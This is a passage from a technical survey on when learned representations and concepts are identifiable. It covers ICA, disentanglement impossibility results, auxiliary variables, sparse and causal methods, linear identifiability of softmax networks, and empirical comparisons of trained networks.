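Suppose t and s are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the measurements are x₁ = t + s and x₂ = s. A statement with t = 0.2 and s = 0.3 has a sum of 0.5, and 0.5²/2 = 0.125 of all cases have a lower sum. Among cases whose sum is exactly 0.5, s is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so 0.3 has rank 0.6. The new code is therefore (0.125, 0.6). The two numbers in this code are independent of each other and together they determine t and s, but each number depends on both concepts. The same procedure would have returned s and t exactly if we had started with x₂, and the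 data alone cannot be used to tell which order is right.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction gives independent coordinates even if the latent variables were not independent. Finding independent features is therefore not evidence that the underlying concepts are independent, let alone that the features match them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version of the result for disentanglement. Let z be two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible maps f give f(z) the same distribution as z while making each coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. If a decoder g generates the data from z, then g∘f⁻¹ generates identical data from f(z). A method that uses only the data must give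 the same answer whether the true latent variables are z or f(z), so in at least one case its coordinates are mixtures of the true ones.

One such f converts t and s separately to Gaussian variables by matching ranks, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of the pair, which is a round Gaussian cloud. If t and s are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f sends (0.5, 0.5) to itself and (0.5, 0.9) to (0.82, 0.82). The two statements differ only in sentiment, but f gives them different values in both coordinates.

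### Choosing models without labels

The theorem covers all possible data-generating processes, but Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data might have structure that a network's inductive biases happen to match. They therefore also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets of simple images whose true factors, such as shape and position, were known. The models were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which push the distribution of z towards a chosen one, usually independent Gaussians. The study used six variants, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, and measured disentanglement with six metrics.

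On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases a run with a bad setting scored higher than a run with a good setting because it had a better seed.

A researcher with labels could keep the good runs, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings where labels existed and reusing them elsewhere. On the same data set and metric but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the metric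 changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, reports that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled, so even with labels the best run can depend on the metric.

These were small models trained on toy images, and later methods, described below, have done better by adding assumptions. The experiment still matters because nearly all the variants made the sampled coordinates uncorrelated, as their designers intended, but this was not enough to make them match the true factors.

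### Why non-Gaussian variables fix the axes

If the map from latent variables to data is linear, the researcher can whiten the data, which means transforming it so that all coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Only a rotation or reflection then remains unknown. Whether the data determine it depends on the shape of the distribution.

Let t and s be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(t² + s²)/2). Rotating by 45 degrees gives

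u = (t + s)/√2, v = (s − t)/√2,

and since u² + v² = t² + s², the density of (u, v) has the same form. The new coordinates are also independent Gaussians, and no test on the data can distinguish them from the old ones. The same holds for any other angle.

Now let t and s be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The same rotation gives four equally likely cases.

| t | s | u | v |
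|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The product uv is 0 in every row and both averages are 0, so u and v are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because each is 0 half the time and independent variables would then both be 0 in a quarter of cases, which never happens. A researcher who requires independence can therefore reject this rotation. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees preserve independence, and these just swap the axes or reverse their signs.

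*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) points out that there are too few correlations to determine the mixing matrix. Two measurements give two variances and one covariance, but the matrix has four unknown entries. These three numbers fully describe a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, whereas other distributions contain more information. In the example, the average of t⁴ is 1 and the average of u⁴ is 2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable with the same variance. Mixing makes a variable more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests, so ICA can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions.

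*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) summarises Comon's 1994 theorem. If independent sources are mixed by an invertible linear map, they are identifiable up to order and scale (including sign) exactly when at most one of them is Gaussian. One Gaussian source is allowed because the remaining ambiguity comes from rotating Gaussian sources among themselves, which requires at least two.

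The independence assumption is hard for concepts to meet. In the earlier example, truth and common belief, each +1 or −1, agree in 95 per cent of cases. ICA has to return uncorrelated coordinates, so it cannot return both concepts. A common version that measures departures from a Gaussian using fourth powers would return their sum and their difference. An interpreter would find one feature that gives the shared value of truth and belief when they agree, and another that is active only on misconceptions and surprising truths.

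Non-Gaussianity also stops helping once the map can be nonlinear, because the bell-curve recipe first makes each variable Gaussian, and any rotation is then possible again. Another assumption is needed to rule out the rival solutions.

### A second variable that changes the concepts' distribution

Texts come with a source, a date and often an author. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, show that such an auxiliary variable, u, can take the place of linearity. They build on *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), and also prove that a latent distribution that does not depend on any observed variable always leaves the model unidentifiable. (From here on u stands for the auxiliary variable and no longer for a rotated coordinate.)

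A changing distribution helps rule out incorrect coordinates. Suppose truth (t) and sentiment (s) are independent Gaussians within each of two sources of text. In source A, t has variance 4 and s has variance 1, and in source B these variances are swapped. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the two coordinates is (variance of s − variance of t)/2, which is −1.5 in A and +1.5 in B. These covariances cancel if the researcher pools equal numbers of texts from A and B. If the sources are kept separate, the researcher can see that the rotated coordinates are dependent in both and rule them out.

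Some differences between the sources are not enough to rule out the rotated coordinates. If t and s both had variance 1 in A and 4 in B, the rotated coordinates would still be independent in each source. They would also be independent if both variances stayed at 1 and only the averages changed.

Khemakhem and colleagues generalise this to nonlinear maps. They assume that, given u, the latent variables z₁, …, zₙ are independent and that each follows an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The distribution of zᵢ then depends on k functions of it, collected in Tᵢ(zᵢ), with weights λᵢ(u) that vary with u. For a Gaussian these functions are zᵢ and zᵢ². If there is no noise, comparing two values of u gives

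log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ Tᵢ(zᵢ)·[λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] + constant.

The nonlinear map stretches some regions of space and compresses others, but this effect is the same for every u, so it cancels in the subtraction. The left side depends only on the data, so any other model that fits the data must reproduce it. Each additional value of u gives one linear equation for the nk unknown quantities Tᵢ(zᵢ). With nk + 1 values of u, and weights that change in sufficiently different ways, these equations determine the quantities up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

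Under mild extra conditions, the linear map reduces to a reordering when k is at least 2, or when k = 1 and the function Tᵢ both rises and falls, as zᵢ² does. Each learned coordinate then depends on a single latent variable. Gaussians are an exception when only their means change, because rotations remain possible, as in the small case above.

Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data with five latent variables and an auxiliary variable u that took 40 values. Their identifiable VAE reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while three VAEs that did not use u failed to recover the latent variables. They also tested an older method, which trains a classifier to predict u and uses the classifier's internal representation to estimate the latent variables. When a single latent variable was enough to predict u, the classifier became highly accurate without separating the latent variables,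 just as a probe can be accurate without capturing its concept.

The number of contexts required is a practical obstacle. Two Gaussian concepts whose means and variances both change require five values of u, and a hundred such concepts require 201. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) raises the same problem for tasks with little side information. The concepts must also be independent within each context, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticizes this assumption because such a model cannot capture dependencies between concepts. Truth and belief, for example, would not be independent in most sources.

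It also isn't obvious that the theorem applies to a network's activations on text, which are continuous numbers computed from discrete words. The published paper claimed that the theorem covered discrete data too, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data.

### Pairs of inputs that differ in few concepts

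Researchers can use pairs of inputs to recover concepts instead of assuming independence. They assume that the two inputs in a pair differ in only a few concepts, without needing to know which ones, and look for a coordinate system in which as few coordinates as possible change between the two inputs.

Suppose some pairs of samples differ only in truth and others only in sentiment. In the original coordinates, only one coordinate changes per pair, but after a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates change. Requiring sparse changes therefore rules out the rotation, even if the concepts are Gaussian or correlated. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss sparse shift autoencoders, which are trained on the differences between paired samples. The concepts that vary are identifiable up to order and scale, but the method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

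The choice of pairs matters more than their number. Negating a statement to vary its truth also flips whether it is believed. When negated, "Paris is the capital of France" goes from true and believed to false and disbelieved, while "bats are blind" goes from false and believed to true and disbelieved. The numbers for truth and belief both change in each pair, but only their sum changes in the first and only their difference in the second, so a method that looks for sparse changes would choose the sum and difference instead of truth and belief.

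Better pairs vary one concept at a time. "Bananas are berries" and "bananas are nuts" differ in truth, but most people believe neither. "Bats are blind" and "bats are reptiles" are both false, but only the first is widely believed. Enough pairs of both kinds would favour the intended axes. But to design them, the researcher must already have thought of belief as a rival to truth.

### Interventions and several environments

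Concepts also influence one another. For example, whether a claim is true affects whether people believe it. Causal representation learning, which studies how to recover causally related latent variables, allows for this influence but typically requires data from several interventions on those variables, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues explain. An intervention changes the mechanism that produces one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Data from several environments can also work if the environments differ in a similarly limited way.

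The subtraction from the section on auxiliary variables shows why this helps. If two collections of text differ only in how true their statements tend to be, then everything else about a statement, given its degree of truth, has the same distribution in both. The difference between their log densities is then a function of truth alone, and a researcher can estimate it without truth labels. No rival that mixes truth with sentiment differently can reproduce this function. If it takes a different value for each degree of truth, it identifies truth up to a change of scale.

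If the two collections differ only in how people form beliefs, their log densities differ by a function of both belief and its cause, truth, so comparing them does not isolate belief. The remaining ambiguity therefore depends on which variables the intervention affects and whether it removes the influence of their causes. In favourable cases, only the variables' order and scale remain undetermined, but variables that always change together can be identified only as a block.

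Suitable collections of text are hard to find because a corpus with more false statements usually also differs in topic and style. These interventions act on the process that produces the text, so they test something different from steering, which acts on the network's activations and is covered in a later section.

### Restrictions on the map from concepts to data

Linear ICA recovers concepts by requiring the map from concepts to data to be linear. Weaker restrictions on the map can also rule out alternative solutions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) frames the general problem as choosing a class of maps and a class of distributions that together leave few alternatives.

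One option is near-isometry, which means that the map hardly changes distances. Suppose two trained models have encoders f and f′, decoders g and g′, and identical outputs. The map from one representation to the other is then g′⁻¹∘g. If neither decoder changes distances, this map doesn't either, so it must be rigid, that is, a combination of rotation, reflection and shift. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version. If each decoder stretches or compresses small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the representations agree up to a rigid map and an error of

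ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root makes this less forgiving than it looks. For L = 0.01 it is 0.14, and for L = 0.1 it is already 0.46.

Applying linear ICA to the representation removes the remaining rotation, so two training runs agree up to order and sign, with a modified error. The assumptions so far concern only the model, and the result is statistical identifiability. To conclude that the representation matches the latent variables, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the true data-generating process is nearly isometric and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. For ICA to recover the concepts, the concepts must also be independent and non-Gaussian.

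On synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA did about as well as the best specialised methods. This improves considerably on the 2018 results, and it is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it relies on an additional assumption, near-isometry. That assumption seems more natural for simple images than for text. Moving an object slightly changes an image slightly, but changing a single word can make a true statement false, while a complete paraphrase may leave its truth unchanged.

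Another restriction is that the map from concepts to measurements is sparse, meaning that each concept influences only some of the measurements and each influences a different set. Suppose two measurements depend only on truth, two only on sentiment, and one on both, for six dependencies in total. Any pair of coordinates that mixes the concepts needs at least seven, so choosing the representation with the fewest dependencies recovers the concepts. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that this kind of sparsity can rule out the alternative representations built by rotating Gaussian variables.

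Relying on the condition can also lead to the wrong representation. If the first measurement depends on truth and sentiment and the second on sentiment alone, the correct representation has three dependencies. Using the two measurements themselves as coordinates needs only two, so the sparsest representation is wrong. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* criticises earlier work for guaranteeing nothing unless every source meets the condition. Under the full set of conditions, the coordinates are determined except for their order and a separate transformation of each. This sparsity is a property of the map, whereas sparse autoencoders assume that few concepts are active in any one input. A later section covers the theory behind that assumption.

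Additivity requires the data to be a sum of terms, each depending on one concept or one block of concepts. An image of several objects that do not overlap roughly fits this form. Suppose one measurement is t². In the rotated coordinates a and b of the earlier example, it becomes (a² − 2ab + b²)/2. The term in ab depends on both coordinates, so the rotated version is not additive and is ruled out. If every measurement is linear, no such term appears, and additivity does not rule out the rotation. Additivity therefore helps only when the terms are sufficiently curved, in which case it identifies each block up to an invertible transformation within the block. Language often violates additivity. In "the film was not good", for example, the effect of "not" depends on the word after it.

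### Identifiability as the overlap of two sets

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that proofs for several of these cases share a common structure. In their framework, an explanation of the activations consists of a distribution of concepts and a possibly noisy map from concepts to activations. The assumptions specify which distributions and maps are allowed.

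Let τ be an invertible transformation of the concepts, such as a rotation. It belongs to the first set if it turns an allowed distribution of concepts into another allowed one. It belongs to the second set if applying τ and then some allowed map gives the same activations as applying an allowed map to the original concepts. A transformation produces a rival explanation only if it is in both sets. Squires and Ravikumar prove that, under two conditions discussed below, if the overlap contains only transformations from some group G, the concepts are identifiable up to G.

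In linear ICA, for example, the map is linear, so the second set consists of the invertible linear maps. If the concepts are independent with variance 1, the first set contains many nonlinear maps, including those of Hyvärinen and Pajunen, but its only linear maps are rotations and reflections, so these form the overlap. Allowing at most one Gaussian concept shrinks the first set further, leaving only changes of order and sign in the overlap. For an unrestricted autoencoder, both sets contain every invertible map, so their overlap does too.

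One condition of the theorem is that all allowed distributions cover the same range of concept values. The other concerns noise, and a two-state example from the paper shows why it is needed. In this example, the concept is either "true" or "false" and the feature is either "active" or "silent" (Squires and Ravikumar use letters for these states).

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
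| Share of statements that are true | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the feature is active on a true statement | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance that the feature is active on a false statement | 0 | 0 |
| Overall share of statements with the feature active | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a statement is true if the feature is silent | 1/2 | 0 |

Both explanations predict that the feature is active half the time, so the activations cannot distinguish them. When the feature is silent, the statement is false under the second explanation but could just as well be true under the first. The first explanation attributes more of the variation to noise in the feature and less to the concept.

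No relabelling of "true" and "false" turns one explanation into the other, so comparing sets of transformations would miss this ambiguity. The theorem therefore requires all allowed maps to share one noise process, for example Gaussian noise with a known covariance, and to differ only in an invertible step before the noise. The noise process must also turn different input distributions into different output distributions. Maps without noise satisfy the condition automatically.

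The theorem does not yet cover auxiliary variables, interventions or labels, which Squires and Ravikumar list as future work. It also does not cover cases where none of the allowed models fits the real process. More generally, Reizinger and colleagues caution that most identifiability results assume infinite data and training that reaches the best possible solution. The entries in the following table hold only under those conditions and the ones described above.

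| Assumption | What remains undetermined | What an interpreter may say |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reconstruction only | Any invertible map | The information is present, but the coordinates have no particular meaning |
| Independent concepts, unrestricted map | Infinitely many mixtures | Independent features need not be concepts |
| Independent concepts, at most one Gaussian, linear map | Order, sign and scale | Each coordinate is one concept |
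| Auxiliary variable that changes the concepts' distribution enough | Order and a separate transformation of each coordinate; a linear map in special cases | Each coordinate follows one concept, but equal steps may not mean equal changes |
| Pairs that differ in few concepts | Order and scale, for concepts that vary separately | These features can have names; concepts that always change together share one |
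| Interventions or suitably different environments | At best, order and scale; otherwise blocks | A concept is separable if the data include changes that isolate it |
| Nearly isometric map | A rigid map, plus an error | Distances and angles are roughly meaningful, but single coordinates are not |
| Each concept influences its own few measurements | Order and a separate transformation of each coordinate | Each coordinate follows one concept |
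| Sum of sufficiently curved terms | Order of the blocks and a transformation within each | Each block has a meaning, but its individual coordinates may not |

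## How far does training to predict fix a network's representation?

Most of the assumptions in the previous table concern the process that generated the data, but language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and image classifiers learn to predict a label. Two networks that make the same predictions on every input may have different representations. How much the representations can differ is a question of statistical identifiability, and it has an exact answer for the last layer before the output.

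### Equal predictions leave a linear map open

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* studies networks that end in a softmax over inner products, a family that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers. For an input x, the last hidden layer gives an activation a(x) of d numbers. The network also stores an output vector g_y for each possible output y. The inner product a(x)·g_y is the score, or logit, of y, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

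p(y | x) = exp(a(x)·g_y) / Σ exp(a(x)·g_k), with the sum over all outputs k.

Multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A's transpose. Since (Aa)·(A⁻ᵀg) = a·g, every logit stays the same, and so does every prediction. (Adding the same vector to all output vectors also has no effect, because it shifts all the logits for an input equally.)

To see that there is no other freedom, take a second network of the same width that gives the same probabilities, with activations a′(x) and output vectors g′_y. The softmax's denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so for any outputs y and k,

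a(x)·(g_y − g_k) = log p(y | x) − log p(k | x) = a′(x)·(g′_y − g′_k).

Choose d such pairs of outputs. Write the differences g_y − g_k as the columns of a matrix D, and the second network's differences as the columns of D′. Then Dᵀa(x) = D′ᵀa′(x), and if D is invertible,

a(x) = (D′D⁻¹)ᵀ a′(x).

The matrix on the right does not depend on x, so the same linear map turns the second network's activations into the first's on every input.

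The proof needs the diversity condition, which requires d pairs of outputs whose differences are linearly independent in both networks. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states a version that only one of the two networks has to meet. The differences between that network's output vectors must span all d dimensions, and so must its activations. The second requirement ensures that the linear map is invertible, because a map that lost a dimension could not produce activations that span all d dimensions.

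### Angles and fitted probes can still change

Let A = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. A maps them to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), whose cosine is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25), or about 0.88. An output vector (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 2), and its logits for the two inputs are 4 and 2 before and after the change. A researcher who compared inputs by cosine similarity would call these two unrelated in one network and nearly identical in the other, although both networks make the same predictions.

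A preserves linear separability, as the first section explained, because a probe's weights can absorb it. But fitting a probe to each network might not give the same classifier. If truth and common belief always agree in the training set, a penalty on large weights makes the probe follow whichever the network codes more strongly, as in the earlier example, and A can change which is stronger. For example, if the last layer codes truth and belief as (c1, c2), a probe fitted after rescaling the layer by diag(2, 0.5) follows truth whenever the two disagree, while one fitted after rescaling by diag(0.5, 2) follows belief. The two probes detect different concepts even though the labels, the fitting method and the networks' predictions are the same.

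Other parts of training can reduce this freedom. For example, a penalty on the squared lengths of both activations and output vectors would generally leave only rotations and reflections. Stretching the activations means shrinking the output vectors to keep the same predictions, and only one balance between the two minimises the total penalty. Angles then become reproducible, but they depend on the penalty as well as on what the network has learned to predict.

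### Directions that predictions do not use

An image classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent differences between output vectors. If its last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, the diversity condition fails, and the predictions don't constrain the representation in at least 503 dimensions. Language models are more likely to meet the condition because they have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and widths of a few thousand. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* notes that randomly initialised output vectors meet the condition with probability 1.

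Marconato and colleagues examine what is still fixed when the condition fails. Only part of each activation then contributes to the inner products. They prove that two networks, even of different widths, make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the contributing parts of their activations and a matching map relates the contributing parts of their output vectors. Two such networks have the same number of contributing dimensions, so the predictions determine that number.

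The remaining part of the activation can be anything. Suppose all the output differences lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. One network's third coordinate might then be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while another's might be the number of words in the statement. A probe could read truth perfectly from the third coordinate in the first network and fail in the second, and no comparison of the networks' outputs would reveal the difference.

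Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all networks with the same predictions share. They define these properties through a query appended to a text. For example, the statement "bats are blind" can be followed by the query "Is this true?", and the network then assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". The network has the linear probing property for this query if a linear probe on the activation for the statement alone reproduces the odds of "yes" against "no" after the query, for every possible statement. This property follows from a more general one, in which a fixed linear map plus a shift takes the activation before the query to the relevant part of the activation after it.

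Their main theorem is that, under the diversity condition, if the more general property involves only the contributing parts of the activations and output vectors, then either all networks with the same predictions have it or none do. The theorem doesn't show that any real model has the property, and a requirement that covers every possible text is very hard to meet.

The target of such a probe is the network's own answer, which avoids some of the trouble with labels. "Is this true?" and "Do most people believe this?" are different queries, and the network may answer them differently for a statement about bats. The probe for each query therefore has a definite target, even if the two answers agree on every statement in a data set. But if a network represented the truth and would give a different answer, the probe would predict the false answer.

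Without the diversity condition, training to predict only partly determines which directions are parallel. In many models the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that exact parallelism within the contributing subspace means that the log odds of one pair are proportional to the log odds of the other in every context. Equivalent networks need not agree on parallelism outside that subspace. For example, if every activation has a third coordinate of 0, the parallel differences (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) can become (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3), which are not parallel, without changing any prediction. This cannot happen under the diversity condition, because equivalent networks are then related by an invertible linear map, which keeps parallel vectors parallel.

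### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Training minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over the data, which amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p to the network's distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

A small KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not imply that their activations are similar. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, as Nelson and colleagues report.

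For example, suppose two networks each have three outputs with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first coordinate of the activation is then the log odds of the second output against the first, and the second coordinate is the log odds of the third output against the first. Let the second coordinate always be −20 or −40, so that the third output is extremely unlikely. In one network it is −20 for true statements and −40 for false ones. In the other it is −20 for statements about animals and −40 for all others. If the networks agree on the first coordinate, the KL divergence between their outputs is below one ten-millionth for every input. Yet a probe can read truth from the second coordinate of the first network, and no linear map recovers truth from the second network. Both networks meet the diversity condition, so the theorem's conclusion fails here only because the predictions are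 not exactly equal.

The KL divergence weights each discrepancy by the probability of the output, so it hardly registers disagreement about very unlikely tokens. The activations depend on log probabilities, where the same disagreement is large. Nielsen and colleagues also derived a distance between predicted distributions for which closeness does imply similar activations. The proof of the exact theorem indicates what such a distance has to control. If the log ratios for the d chosen pairs of outputs differ between the networks by at most δ, then

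‖a(x) − (D′D⁻¹)ᵀ a′(x)‖ ≤ √d · δ / s,

where s is the smallest singular value of D, a measure of how far the differences between output vectors are from missing a dimension. In the example δ is 20, so the bound is useless. It also becomes weak when s is small, which can easily happen in a layer with thousands of dimensions even if the diversity condition technically holds.

Low training loss doesn't show that two models share a representation. Comparing their log probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens, would be a more direct check.

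### When a classifier recovers the latent variables

The results so far compare networks with each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2025) shows that an ordinary classifier can recover the data's latent variables up to a linear map if the data come from a suitable process.

In one simple process of this kind, the latent variables z form a point on a sphere, all classes are equally common, and the points of class c cluster around a direction v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ is the same for all classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is then also proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so a softmax classifier whose activations are z would make exactly the right predictions. By the earlier theorem, any other classifier of the same width that makes those predictions has activations Az, provided that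 the input determines z and the class directions are diverse enough.

The conclusion depends on the shape of the clusters. If one class, such as "pet", combined a cluster of cats with a separate cluster of goldfish, the probability of that class would no longer have the softmax form in z, and a perfect classifier would have to use other coordinates. For a language model the classes are next tokens, so the conclusion requires the contexts before a given token to form one such cluster. This seems implausible for a word like "the", which can follow almost anything.

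Reizinger and colleagues suggest that results like this help explain why networks trained with different objectives often arrive at similar representations, since many of these objectives are forms of cross-entropy. There is also some evidence from real images. According to Nelson and colleagues, the classifier paper found that linear probes could decode ImageNet-X concepts from a network trained to tell individual images apart, but it did not clearly show that single coordinates matched single concepts.

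### Layers further from the output

The theorems above cover only the last hidden layer, whereas the truth and deception probes described earlier mostly read middle layers. Nelson and colleagues address this gap. They split a network into an encoder f, which computes the layer of interest, and a decoder g, which computes the output from that layer and may be nonlinear. They require g to be locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for any two nearby activations z and z′,

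‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

If L = 0, the decoder preserves small distances exactly. The decoder must also be smooth and map different activations to different outputs, and the set of possible activations must be convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

For two networks with equal outputs, the previous section combined the two decoders into a map from one representation to the other. This map changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². If Δ is the largest distance between two activations, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. A theorem from geometry says that such a map lies close to a rigid one, which gives the error bound quoted there,

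ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

and it applies to every input, not just on average.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much. The constant c grows with the number of dimensions, and Nelson and colleagues calculate that it is about 18.8 for three. With L = 0.01, the bound is then about 2.7Δ. Two representations that share one point are at most roughly 2Δ apart under any rotation, so the theorem adds no information in this case. To bring the bound below Δ in three dimensions, the decoder would have to preserve distances to within about 0.14 per cent, and the requirement is stricter with more dimensions. One of the paper's examples, a white square that varies in position and size, is far outside this range, because L is already 1 if the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest.

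The application to language models also appears to have a gap. Nelson and colleagues treat the last hidden layer as the output, but the theorem requires equal outputs, and equal predictions fix that layer only up to a linear map. Suppose the part of the network between the layer of interest and the last hidden layer copies its input. Then L = 0, and the theorem would determine the last hidden layer up to a rigid map, which the example with diag(2, 0.5) contradicts. One could instead use the logits minus their mean as the output, because these are equal when the predictions are, but this would further assume that the output vectors also preserve distances.

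Two other conditions are hard to meet for text. One requires the set of possible activations to be convex, but a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length has only finitely many possible activations, and a finite set of separate points is not convex. The other is a problem because in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, later layers combine activations from different positions in the text. The decoder therefore needs the activations at all positions as input, while a probe usually takes only one.

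Whitening the representation and applying ICA can remove the remaining rotation if the coordinates are sufficiently non-Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues prove that the error between two training runs is then at most Kε + K′ε². This does not require the components to be independent, but ICA's best solution must be clearly better than its neighbours. K and K′ become large if it is only slightly better, or if the activations hardly vary in some directions. The second problem is common. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* notes that most of the variation in a deep network's representation tends to lie in a small subspace, with many noisy dimensions left over.

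### How closely trained networks agree

Because the bounds guarantee little, comparing trained networks directly gives better evidence. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* compares them using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate as strongly as possible. A mean correlation of 1 indicates an exact linear relation. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional activations, designed so that all the conditions held, the mean correlation between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained on small photographs, the correlation rose with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers, from 64 to 8,192 units.

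The paper also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 2,000 sentences. Correlations between the models were stronger in the last hidden layer than in three earlier layers. This fits the theory, which covers only the last layer, but models of different sizes don't make the same predictions, as the theory assumes they do.

Nelson and colleagues tested their own theorem on small autoencoders for handwritten digits. They varied how far the decoder could distort distances by changing a setting of its activation function. Pairs of autoencoders trained from different starting points agreed more closely, up to a rotation, as the measured L fell towards 0, even though the least distorting networks reconstructed the images less well. At the least distorting setting, however, the whole network is linear and its weights are orthogonal. Training then fits both autoencoders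 to the plane in which the images vary most, so their close agreement is unsurprising.

They then compared pairs of larger networks, with the two networks in each pair trained independently on the same data. The networks were Pythia-160M language models, ResNet-18 image classifiers, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. Each number in the table is the average error after alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between two activations.

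| Pair | Reordering and signs only | ICA, then reordering and signs | Rigid map and one overall scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the Pythia models excellent. But an error of 0.131 is hard to judge, because most pairs of activations are closer together than the most distant pair, and they report no error for unrelated representations. The figures also come from the networks' training data.

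The columns only partly match the theory. For Pythia and ResNet-18, theory guarantees agreement only up to a linear map, but a rigid map fits nearly as well. Something other than prediction, perhaps regularisation or the shared architecture, seems to restrict the stretching. For the masked autoencoders, the theorem predicts agreement up to a nearly rigid map, but allowing any linear map cuts the error by more than half in both pairs, so these representations evidently differ by a good deal of stretching. A linear map always fits at least as well as a rigid one because it has more adjustable numbers, but this is true of every row, not just the autoencoders.

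ICA used no information about which activations corresponded across the two networks. It closed 25 per cent of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map for Pythia, 59 and 38 per cent for the masked autoencoders, and 40 per cent for ResNet-18. Single coordinates were therefore only partly reproducible. The Pythia comparison used the last hidden layer, so it did not test the extension to middle layers of language models.

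### Recovering known factors and separating biology from noise

To test structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, then applied ICA to the learned representations. The scores below measure modularity, which is how far each learned coordinate depends on only one true factor. The best possible score is 1.

| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | Best specialised method with continuous coordinates | Best method with discrete coordinates |
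|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

ICA makes a large difference on the three sets of computer-generated images and almost none on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm. Methods that allow each coordinate only a limited set of values do better on every data set. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the settings for each method, so the scores show what is possible with labels. Someone without labels would still face the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found.

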